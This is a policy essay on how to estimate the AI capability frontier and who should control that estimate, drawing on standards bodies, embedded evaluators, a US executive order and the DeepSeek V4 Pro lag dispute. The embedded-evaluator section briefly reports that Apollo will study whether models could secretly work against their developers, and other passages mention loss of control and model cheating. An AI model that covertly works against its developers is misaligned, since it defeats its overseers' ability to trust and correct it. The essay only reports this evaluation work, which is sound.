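An estimator without access to unreleased models will underestimate the frontier by the amount it advances between a model's completion and release. If the frontier rises 15 ECI points a year and companies release each model four months after finishing it, the best public model will be about 5 points behind the best internal one.

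The delay distorts estimates of the pace of progress only if it changes. Suppose it grows from two months to six over a year. The internal frontier rises 15 points, but the public frontier rises only 10. An official using public models would conclude that progress had slowed by a third, although it hadn't slowed.

Delays change, sometimes because of governments. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department placed Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls days after their launch, and Anthropic had to disable both models worldwide for about two weeks. OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at first to avoid the same outcome, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

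An estimator could ask companies how long they hold models back and add 1.25 points for each month. But this assumes that internal models are still improving at the old rate, and regulators often want to find out whether they are. If AI had started to speed up research inside the companies, the correction would be too small.

### Hassabis's standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a new American body that would get access to AI models before their public release. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that supervises brokerage firms. The industry funds FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it.

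The new body that Hassabis proposes in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* would develop tests and work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on those related to national security. He writes that it would need substantial funding, mostly from industry, to pay for computing power and attract very good technical staff. He would include independent experts and open-source representatives on its board. Axios, which interviewed him, reported that independent members would hold a majority and sit alongside representatives of industry and government.

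An independent majority could outvote the companies, but it would not protect the budget. If four companies each paid a quarter of it, any of them could threaten to withdraw its share after an unwelcome result. A compulsory levy would remove that threat. FINRA has a similar protection, because American law requires most firms that sell securities to the public to join it. Hassabis also doesn't specify who would choose the independent members, and a majority the companies picked would offer less protection.

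Developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective and robust, the government could require every frontier model to pass them before deployment in the United States. The rules would cover open and closed models from any country. But if a company used a model internally for six months before release, the body would still not see it until five months into that use.

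The body would designate as "Frontier-class" any model that met certain thresholds on benchmarks the body chose. It would update these tests perhaps every quarter, replacing saturated ones. Developers would help design the tests at first, but the body would eventually create its own and keep them secret. Any organisation with a frontier-class model would become a "Frontier Lab", and the body would encourage it to adopt good practices such as strong cybersecurity and publishing technical details. Models below the thresholds would be exempt.

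Which models count as frontier-class would depend on how the thresholds combine. In the earlier example, Model B scored 64 overall but 85 in biology, while the overall leader, Model D, scored 78 in biology. If a model had to reach 80 in every field, neither would be frontier-class. If 80 in any one field were enough, B would qualify on biology alone. Hassabis leaves this choice to the body. The body would also decide whether to raise the thresholds as the best models improve, or to keep the required ability the same and only replace saturated tests.

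The body would therefore make policy as well as measure capability. When developers helped design the tests, a company whose model was near the threshold would have reason to favour tests on which the model did badly.

Hassabis expects companies to want the designation because it would carry prestige. This is plausible while the tests are voluntary, but once failing them could block a release, a company with a borderline model might prefer to be exempt.

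TechCentral reported that the chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan within a day. It also quoted Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who pointed out that comparable international bodies worked because countries faced real consequences for ignoring them. Hassabis also did not explain how an American body would get Chinese developers to submit their models.

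In *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, thezvi recounts an objection from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that the plan covers how to tell whether models are dangerous but not what to do if they are. The objection is a little unfair, since the body could eventually bar failing models from the American market and coordinate a slowdown. But Hassabis doesn't specify what result would justify a slowdown or how the body would enforce it.

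### Industry influence and a federal agency

Gabriela Ramos, who oversaw UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, argues that efforts like Hassabis's would give companies too much influence over how the body is run, financed and organised. She thinks companies that profit from a product should not be the only ones to assess its risks or decide how much risk society should accept. She wants governments to build the expertise themselves and create an independent institution to oversee the market.

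Her objection applies more strongly to letting companies set thresholds than to letting them pay for measurement. A public body can collect fees from an industry without giving it seats on the board. But building that expertise would take time, and CAISI's recent history suggests that public funding alone doesn't make an estimator stable.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wants a larger role for government. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Outside testers would have to examine every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block models that posed unacceptable risks, subject to safeguards against political favouritism.

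Amodei would let either a government agency or authorised private organisations do the testing, so his plan is closer to Hassabis's than the comparison with aviation suggests. The main difference is that the government would clearly hold the power to block a model. Amodei's plan also uses compute to trigger testing, so nobody would need to estimate the frontier to know which models to test. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls.

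### From federal oversight to a private body

Hassabis hoped the body would be running by the end of 2026. According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), he stepped down from running Google's AI work in August, became chair of Google DeepMind, and has said he will spend more time on policy.

In September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, The Straits Times, 2026). Later that month, The Information reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight (*Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, 2026). They hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

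The companies had originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The chief executives of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea, according to a Chinese account of The Information's report (李, 2026, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*). The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it did anything more.

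The body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing and for reporting safety incidents, certify outside auditors, and choose the benchmarks used to decide which models need evaluation. The working group has not settled whether the body would test models itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI. The group doesn't expect Meta or many open-source developers to be in the first round of evaluations, although their models could come under the standards later if they became capable enough. Some people in the industry worry that the body will put competitors, especially open-source developers, at a disadvantage.

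The plan keeps the industry funding in Hassabis's proposal but drops the government supervision that was supposed to balance it. Three companies near the frontier would help decide which models count as frontier models. They could burden smaller rivals by setting the threshold low, or exempt their own second-best models by setting it high.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised to give independent evaluators access to Anthropic comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman quickly promised the same at OpenAI. These "embedded evaluators" would work inside the companies, where they could examine models during training and talk to the people who build them.

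Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays for Faculty's work and already ran a joint business group with Accenture, as Tom's Guide notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

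As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were also seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to sources quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors.

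Anthropic announced its agreement with the outside evaluator METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators have less favourable terms. For example, SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

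OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Depending on the work, the evaluators can see unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI can ask the evaluators to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that they get less access than Altman promised.

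More evaluators may become available. Six companies that signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September, including Google, Meta and Nvidia, have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

Most of this work concerns safeguards and misbehaviour rather than the models' capabilities. Estimating the frontier would require evaluators to give the same tests to every leading company's best internal model and repeat them regularly. A four-month project is too short for that, since the frontier rises about 5 points in that time. Evaluators may also struggle to check a company's figure for training compute without access to the model's design.

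One measure under discussion to prevent leaks would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, but under that rule none of its embedded staff could compare the two companies' models directly. Staff at each company could still give its model the same test and send only the scores to colleagues outside.

### Several estimators

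Each candidate has a different weakness, which is a good reason to use several. Epoch AI could publish an estimate that anyone can recompute, METR could measure internal models, and a government institute such as CAISI could run secret tests of dangerous abilities. If CAISI stopped publishing or a company ended METR's access, the others could continue. A developer that wanted to manipulate the baseline would also have to mislead all of them.

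This works only if their errors are independent. The ECI includes METR's time horizons, so an error in those would affect both. The field also has few experienced people. The working group for the companies' new body has considered Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, an adviser to CAISI, as possible scientific advisers, although it had not approached everyone on its list.

Several estimators would also cost more and produce different figures. If Epoch AI put the leader at 167 and a government institute with better tools put it at 171, the earlier rule for models within 8 points of the best would cover a model at 162 on the first figure but not the second. Some differences would be easier to resolve because the estimators were measuring different things, such as released models and internal ones. Publishing the list of models and the test conditions with each figure would show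 where this had happened.

Amodei's proposal to authorise private testers carries another risk if developers can choose among them. A developer that wanted to avoid duties could go to whichever tester usually gave its kind of model the lowest score, and testers that depended on fees would have reason to give low scores. A regulator could prevent this by assigning the testers itself. It would also have to decide in advance which figure for the leader counts. Otherwise, the developer of the model at 162 would cite 171 as the leader's score.

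## How free of political control the estimator should be

When estimators disagree about the leading model's score, someone has to decide which figure counts, and whoever holds office will often prefer one of them. Political insulation means legal and practical arrangements that stop office-holders from dictating the estimate. Many countries protect their central banks and statistical offices this way, but the United States has so far done little of this for AI. An executive order of June 2026 lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), whom the president can dismiss at any time, decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

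### The argument for insulation

The argument runs as follows:

1. The estimate has large consequences.
2. Office-holders can gain by moving it.
3. Outsiders can't easily check it.
4. People who gain by moving the estimate should therefore not be the ones who set it.

In the earlier example, four points on the leader's score decided whether the model at 162 had duties. But high stakes are also a reason to want elected people in charge, because voters can remove a minister who gets things wrong, while an insulated estimator can repeat the same mistake for years. Even Epoch AI reported the errors in FrontierMath only about 18 months after launching it, and an estimator with secret tests and a guaranteed job would have been less likely to find them. An estimator protected from dismissal therefore needs a duty to publish its methods and correct its errors.

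If politicians control the estimate, a government that wants to spare a national champion could exempt it by finding that the leader is further ahead, and a president who dislikes a company could find that its model is dangerous. Experts have interests too. Some have spent their careers warning about AI and would welcome a lower threshold, and others hope to work for the companies they measure. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* observes that the people able to test frontier models properly increasingly work in the private sector, so an estimator would have to recruit from the industry. If it were protected only from politicians, the companies could end up controlling it, particularly if they also fund it. Still, colleagues and rivals can contradict a biased expert more easily than an official who can give them orders.

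Anyone can retest a released model, but only a few people can test an unreleased one, so estimates based on unreleased models are harder to check. Some of the relevant evidence is also secret, which is the best argument for a government estimator. IBM's *White House order creates classified benchmark for advanced AI models* quotes Chris Lehane of OpenAI, who points out that the government knows about security threats and has classified systems that companies can't see. A non-profit could measure how well a model hacks a practice network, but not whether it could get into a real military one. The estimator may therefore need security clearances, but that is no reason for politicians to direct it, since statistical offices also handle confidential tax and census records without letting ministers decide the results.

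Setting the estimate is only partly a technical job, although the conclusion assumes that it is one. The Council on Foreign Relations finds that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment", and where the science is unsettled, the choice of method can matter more than the data. METR's decision about how to count cheating was one such choice. Older statistics have the same problem. In 1996 a commission of economists appointed by the US Senate Finance Committee concluded that the consumer price index overstated inflation by about 1.1 percentage points a year. Correcting it would have reduced pension increases for millions of people. Politicians had a legitimate interest in that decision, as they do in whether an AI index should give more weight to hacking or to mathematics. But they should not choose the method after seeing which companies it would affect.

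### Inflation, jobs and budgets

Official statistics are the best evidence on what happens when governments control a figure that matters to them. In early 2007 the Argentine government replaced the official in charge of the consumer price index. The government had a financial motive to report low inflation, because payments on bonds it had issued rose with the official index.

The economist Alberto Cavallo checked the official inflation figures against prices he collected from supermarket websites between October 2007 and March 2011. His data showed inflation of about 20 per cent a year in Argentina, where the government reported about 8. In Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, the online prices matched official inflation fairly well, so his method is unlikely to explain the Argentine gap. At Argentina's rates, an income linked to the official index would have lost about a third of its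 purchasing power in four years (1.08⁴ / 1.20⁴ ≈ 0.66).

The manipulation continued after outsiders exposed it. From 2011 the government fined consultants who published their own inflation estimates. Opposition members of Congress, who had parliamentary immunity, then began to publish the average of those estimates. The International Monetary Fund formally censured Argentina in 2013. A credible official index returned only in 2016, after a change of government, and until then contracts and bonds tied to the official figure kept using it. Independent estimates of the AI frontier could expose a false official one in the same way, but a company's duties would still depend on the official figure unless the law provided otherwise. AI researchers also often lack the kind of public data Cavallo used, since anyone could look up the prices of everyday goods.

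The American case is less clear. On 1 August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July and cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. President Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day and claimed without evidence that the figures were rigged. The bureau revises its estimates every month as late survey replies arrive. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed commissioner in his first term, called the dismissal groundless and said that commissioners see the figures only after the staff have finished them.

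McEntarfer had a four-year term, but the law let the president end it early. A month after her dismissal, the bureau still published bad news, reporting just 22,000 new jobs for August and revising June to a net loss. The career staff, a published method and a fixed release date seem to have protected the figures better than the commissioner's term protected her. An AI estimator would be harder to protect because it would have a small staff and no decades-old method. It would also need to revise its scores often, as Epoch AI does, and any revision that happened to suit someone would look suspicious.

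The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) shows how a political body can have an estimator that both parties use. Congress created the office in 1974 to stop depending on the president's budget figures. The leaders of the two chambers jointly appoint its director for four years, after hearing from both budget committees, and the law requires them to ignore party affiliation. Either chamber can dismiss the director by passing a resolution. The office estimates what bills would cost, makes no recommendations about whether to pass them, and publishes reviews of the accuracy of its past forecasts.

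The CBO is far from free of politics. Congress funds it, can replace its director, and can set its figures aside, as the Senate majority did with the usual budget baseline in 2025. It is protected because the president has no say over it and the parties alternate in controlling Congress, so each has reason to want an office it can accept when out of power. A similar office for AI would need the power to demand information from private companies, which the CBO lacks.

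### Insulating the estimate but not the margin

The CBO's division of labour suggests a middle position in which an insulated body estimates the baseline and elected officials decide the margin and the duties. Britain divides responsibility for inflation in a similar way. The government sets the 2 per cent target, the Office for National Statistics measures prices, and the Bank of England sets interest rates.

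Suppose the estimator puts the leading model at 167 and the minister has set a margin of 8 points, so the threshold is 159. The minister wants to exempt a company whose model scores 162. If she controls the estimate, she can have the leader's score "corrected" to 171, which raises the threshold to 163, and nobody outside will know why. If she controls only the margin, she has to announce that it will fall from 8 points to less than 5. Newspapers and rival companies will ask for the reason, and she may have a good one. She also can't help that company without helping every other company with a model between 159 and 162.

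A minister who can change the margin whenever she likes can cancel out the estimate. If the leader's score rises from 167 to 171 and the minister widens the margin from 8 points to 12, the threshold stays at 159. That might be good policy, but the threshold would no longer follow the frontier. Fixing the margin for a year at a time would prevent her from reacting to each new score.

It is harder to say who should make choices that are partly technical and partly political, such as which abilities count, whether to test a model with its safeguards removed, and how to treat a model that has a 55 per cent chance of being within the margin. A sensible division would be for officials to state what the baseline is for and how much certainty a decision needs, and to leave the tests and the statistics to the estimator. Both should make their choices before the scores come in. Some disputes would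 remain, but people could see who had made each choice.

### Executive Order 14409

The American order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), does not divide the work in this way. It gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. It also required them to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and other officials.

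The order also called for a voluntary framework that lets developers ask whether a model they are building is covered, and give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it. The government helps choose those partners, which may include operators of critical infrastructure. The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence. Developers can decline to share their models, but Breaking Defense (2026) noted that they can't opt out of the NSA's benchmarking.

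| Decision | Who makes it | What the public knows |
|---|---|---|
| Which abilities to test | the president, in the order | hacking and other cyber abilities |
| Which tests to use | the NSA and other agencies | nothing, because the tests are classified |
| Where the threshold is | the NSA's director | nothing, because the threshold is classified |
| How long the review lasts | the president, in the order | up to 30 days |
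| Who gets early access | developers and the government | no criteria |

The president openly made a policy choice about the length of the review. Trump refused to sign an earlier draft that allowed 90 days. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that he refused because he didn't want the government to slow innovation. People can agree or disagree with that choice, but they can't do the same with the threshold. The official who sets the threshold also has no protection from the president, who dismissed an earlier NSA director, General Timothy Haugh, in April 2025 without a public explanation.

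The agencies were due to finish the benchmark and the threshold by 1 August, but it is uncertain whether they have. Two days after the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official said that the voluntary framework "was complete by the deadline" but did not separately confirm that the benchmark was ready. In September, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model for review and that the process had been productive. So reviews have begun, but officials could review a volunteered model without a finished benchmark. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed which models it covers among the questions outsiders could not answer.

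Part of the framework has leaked. People briefed by the White House told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that a covered model must be closed, have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and pose a national security risk. If so, the order has produced a relative threshold, since the state of the art moves. But the framework reportedly doesn't clearly define the state of the art or a national security risk, so officials could count a model 2 points behind the leader as state of the art and one 3 points behind as ordinary, and neither developer could show that the officials had broken a rule. The order also gives companies no rights they could enforce in court.

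Leaving out open-weight models is another policy choice. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that this exempts the Chinese models that concern Washington most, but that some American developers of open models fear customers will prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval.

### Which parts need to be secret

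Secrecy is useful because, as Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* explains, adversaries could use public tests to work out which exploits the government can and can't detect. If the questions were public, developers could also train their models on them, as they can with any public benchmark.

These reasons apply to the test questions and perhaps to detailed results, but much less to the threshold. An adversary learns little from knowing that the government reviews every model that can break into a specified type of network without help, while a developer needs to know this to plan a launch. The reasons hardly apply to the framework, which covers matters such as confidentiality and who may handle the models. The order doesn't classify the framework. The White House official's explanation was that unclassified information isn't something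 "we are going to broadcast" to everyone, which states a policy but doesn't give a security reason for it.

Keeping test questions secret doesn't require an intelligence agency. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency within the Department of Commerce, started a programme in July that tests models on data developers can't access, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The National Security Agency (NSA) is more useful where the test depends on classified knowledge of weaknesses in real systems.

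Tech Policy Press objects that companies will presumably learn how their own models score while the public learns nothing. Even some of the people who build the models may not find out, because they lack security clearance. The order doesn't require the agencies to report the results to Congress and gives the Government Accountability Office no particular role in checking them. The usual defence of political control is that voters and legislators can correct it, but that defence is weaker if they never see the estimates.

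The secrecy also doesn't apply equally to all companies. The large ones attended the White House briefing in August. Suppose the threshold corresponds to 160 on the ECI and two companies each have a model at 161, but only one company knows the threshold. That company can schedule its launch around a 30-day review or make a version that stays just below the threshold. The other may learn that its model is over the threshold only after it has announced a launch date. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from the left and the right wants the framework published.

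In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit that studies science policy, concentrates on a different fault. It criticises the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide whether a model meets it, with no qualified outsider to catch errors. The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models, while federal agencies keep the final decision. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners.

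These centres have secure buildings and experienced staff, so they would probably catch many technical errors. They would also be well protected from the industry because they don't depend on AI companies for money. But the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors and already has contracts with them, so they would be poorly protected from the government. Publishing at least a summary of any disagreement between the assessor and the NSA would make it harder for officials to overrule an assessment quietly.

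Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests a different compromise, which would keep the detailed tests secret but add a public screen based on compute or capability. Export controls on hardware already work like this. Developers would know whether to expect a review, and outsiders could see whether the government had skipped a company that met the public test. The screen could use a published index for the baseline, so the secret tests would be used only to judge how dangerous a model is.

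Representative Lori Trahan, whose FRONTIER Act would give the work to a civilian-led body, argues that a civilian agency "can be seen and questioned". Civilian leadership would help with secrecy but would not by itself insulate the estimator from political control. The Bureau of Labor Statistics and CAISI are both civilian agencies, and CAISI has lost two directors this year. CAISI was also renamed after an executive order directed agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. The new name doesn't alter any test result, but it shows how directly a president can control what such a body publishes.

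### Selective use of the power

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned of "potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* relays his concern, from an interview with The Register, that the government helps decide who gets early access to the best models. Officials could reward friendly customers and hinder a developer they disliked.

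The government had already been in conflict with Anthropic. Shortly before Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, the Department of Defense labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic sued, and the case was still open in June, when the government imposed the export controls that temporarily shut down Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

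This history doesn't prove that the government singled out Anthropic because of the quarrel. Mythos 5 had strong hacking abilities, so an impartial regulator might also have restricted it. OpenAI's restricted launch of GPT-5.6 suggests that Anthropic was not the only company under pressure, and the administration asked Anthropic, along with OpenAI and Google, to comment on a draft of the framework. But without a published threshold and published scores, outsiders can't check whether the government treated an equally capable model from another company the same way. They therefore can't tell a justified restriction from a punishment, which is also bad for an honest government.

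The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says Congress may want to consider how the suspension affects companies' willingness to comply with the order. The voluntary framework works because companies want to be in the government's "good graces", according to a source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). A company that has seen a competitor's models disabled may not feel free to refuse a review. If so, the government has considerable power over that company without the hearings or appeals a licensing law would bring.

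In principle, AI Futures Project prefers risk assessments of individual companies to uniform limits on compute, but it considers the assessments more vulnerable to a malicious government. A compute limit applies to every frontier company, and an inspector who took a bribe to ignore a violation could be caught by comparing the records with the rule. A risk assessment depends on the assessor's judgement, and no one can prove that the judgement was biased.

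A uniform rule can still hurt some companies more than others. Suppose companies must use 70 per cent of their compute to serve customers. One that already uses 68 per cent will barely have to change, while a research-heavy competitor that uses 30 per cent will have to reorganise completely. An official who knew these figures could choose the percentage to hurt the second company. But she would have to set it publicly, and it would also bind the companies she favoured if their business changed.

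A relative threshold based on a capability index falls between the two. If the index uses public tests and a published formula, anyone can recompute the result. The more it relies on judgement, such as how much effort to put into drawing out a model's abilities, the closer it comes to a risk assessment. An official could order a thorough test of one company's model and a quick test of another's, and each score would look correct on its own. Publishing the time, tools and computing budget for every test would expose the unequal testing.

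### Protective devices

Governments have several ways of protecting an estimator. Each of them stops some kinds of interference and misses others.

| Device | What it is meant to stop | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | a new government replacing the head at once | the law may let the president end the term early |
| Removal only for cause | dismissal over an unwelcome figure | the president can allege a different cause, or a court can strike down the protection |
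| Own budget | threats to cut funding during a dispute | legislators can change the source of funds, and companies that pay may want influence |
| Published methods | unexplained changes to the estimate | outsiders can't repeat classified tests |
| Release calendar | delaying or hurrying a result to suit an announcement | officials can stop the work before the date arrives |

A release calendar would suit AI well because companies launch models at irregular times. If the estimator published the baseline on the first Monday of every quarter, neither a minister nor a company could ask it to wait until after a launch. Having its own budget matters more in AI than in most fields, since testing takes expensive computing power. The Federal Reserve funds itself from its own income, while CAISI depends on Congress for funding.

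For 91 years, the main legal protection for American regulators was removal for cause, which means that the president can dismiss someone only for a reason such as neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court allowed Congress to protect members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) this way in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935. It overruled that decision by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026.

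According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss those who exercise it for him. The FTC exercises such power when it issues binding rules, decides cases against companies or sues them. Dozens of agencies with similar boards do the same, and their members have probably lost their protection from dismissal too. The three dissenting judges objected that the ruling upset more than a century of practice and left its limits unclear.

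The Federal Reserve kept its protection in a separate case on the same day. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that the court, relying on the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", ruled five to four that Fed governor Lisa Cook could stay in her job while her case continued. A new AI estimator would have no such tradition to rely on.

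Cook's case also shows the limits of allowing removal only for cause. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence* reports that the president's stated reason for dismissing her was that she might have made false statements on mortgage agreements, which has nothing to do with how she set interest rates. If any alleged misconduct is enough, a president who dislikes an estimate can search the estimator's past for grounds to dismiss them. A court may eventually reject those grounds, but the estimator has to spend months or years fighting for the job.

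The ruling leaves more room for a body that only measures. The court declined to define the limits of executive power, and its examples all involved acting against private parties. An office that only published a capability score could argue that it exercised no such power, but it is far from certain that this would succeed. Earlier cases had recognised an exception for expert boards without substantial executive power, but that exception came from *Humphrey's Executor*, and the majority said it was overruling whatever was left of that decision. The argument would be weaker still for an estimator that also designated models or set the margin. American law therefore gives drafters an extra reason to separate the estimate from the policy.

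Giving the estimate automatic legal force would blur that separation again. If legal duties applied to every model within 8 points of the official figure, the estimator would in effect decide who has them. Moving the estimator to Congress would probably not solve this, given *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986). Under a law on budget deficits, the head of GAO, whom Congress could remove, reviewed deficit estimates and reported the spending cuts that the president then had to make. The Supreme Court struck down that arrangement because someone whom Congress can remove may not execute the law. A congressional office modelled on the CBO could safely publish a baseline, but an agency under the president would probably have to adopt the figure before it bound anyone. Congress could require the agency to explain publicly any decision to use a different figure.

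Congress can also limit political control without relying on removal protection. The Congressional Research Service mentions Senate approval of appointments, a minimum number of members for any decision, and a supermajority requirement. If a five-member AI board had three members from the president's party and needed four votes to change the baseline, at least one member from the other party would have to agree.

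After *Slaughter*, though, the president could probably dismiss both opposition members. The remaining three could not reach the four votes needed to change the baseline. If it stayed at 167 while the real frontier rose to 182 over a year, the 8-point rule would still start at 159 and cover many models it should have released. A president who wanted stricter rules could therefore get them by leaving the seats empty, while one who wanted lighter rules would have reason to keep the board working.

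Procedural rules are probably the legally safest protection. The Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies. Congress could require the estimator to publish its method in advance, release results on fixed dates, give reasons for every revision and keep the underlying scores for outsiders to check. A president could still replace the estimator, but the replacement would have to follow the same method or change it publicly.

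## The dispute over how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the frontier

The best-documented public disagreement over a frontier baseline is about V4 Pro, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2026. The accompanying technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), said its development trailed the leading models "by approximately 3 to 6 months". On 1 May CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, estimated the lag at about eight months. A model's lag is how long after the frontier it reaches the same level of capability. A rule covering every model less than seven months behind the frontier would have covered V4 Pro under DeepSeek's estimate but not under CAISI's.

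Such estimates also affect wider policy. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind.

### How CAISI arrived at eight months

CAISI tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains and compared it with three American models. Two of the benchmarks were held out, meaning their questions are not public. One is PortBench, a CAISI-built benchmark in which a model must rewrite a software tool in another programming language. The other is a "semi-private" set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2.

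| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench (held out) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 79% | 63% | – | 46% |
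| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| Overall score, with 95% interval | | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 | 800 ± 28 |

The overall scores come from a simple form of item response theory that works with individual questions and gives them all the same slope. CAISI weighted the five domains equally, as well as the benchmarks within each domain. On its scale, a lead of 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5, which leads by 460 points, should solve about 93 per cent of tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

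To turn points into months, CAISI plotted the scores of 35 models, based on 16 benchmarks, against their release dates. It drew one straight line through the American models that had led at the time and another through the Chinese ones. The horizontal distance between the lines is the lag. CAISI also found that the American model closest to V4 Pro in ability was GPT-5, released about eight months earlier.

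If the American frontier rose from 800 to 1,260 points in those eight months, it gained about 57 points a month. An error of 28 points in V4 Pro's score would then change the lag by only two weeks. The published interval is therefore much too narrow to explain why other estimators got four months.

### Other ways to turn points into months

An estimator can also look up which leading model first reached the same score and count the months between the two releases, instead of drawing lines. The result can change abruptly because the frontier moves in jumps. Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025, is an example. Epoch AI gave it an ECI score of 145.05, with an interval from 142.80 to 146.99.

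| Score used for Kimi K2 Thinking | First American model at that level | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 145.05 | o3, from its release in April 2025 | 6.7 months |
| 145.05 | o3, from its announcement in December 2024 | 10.5 months |
| 146.99 | Grok 4, released in July 2025 | 3.9 months |

The first and last rows differ by less than two points. The second row depends on whether unreleased models count, and OpenAI changed o3 before releasing it.

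A third method divides the gap in points by the frontier's rate of progress. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones since January by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points. But at the frontier's longer-run pace of about 15 points a year, gaining 8 points takes 6.4 months. Both figures are correct. Four months is how long ago the frontier was at the open-weight models' current level, and 6.4 months is how long the frontier would usually take to gain 8 points.

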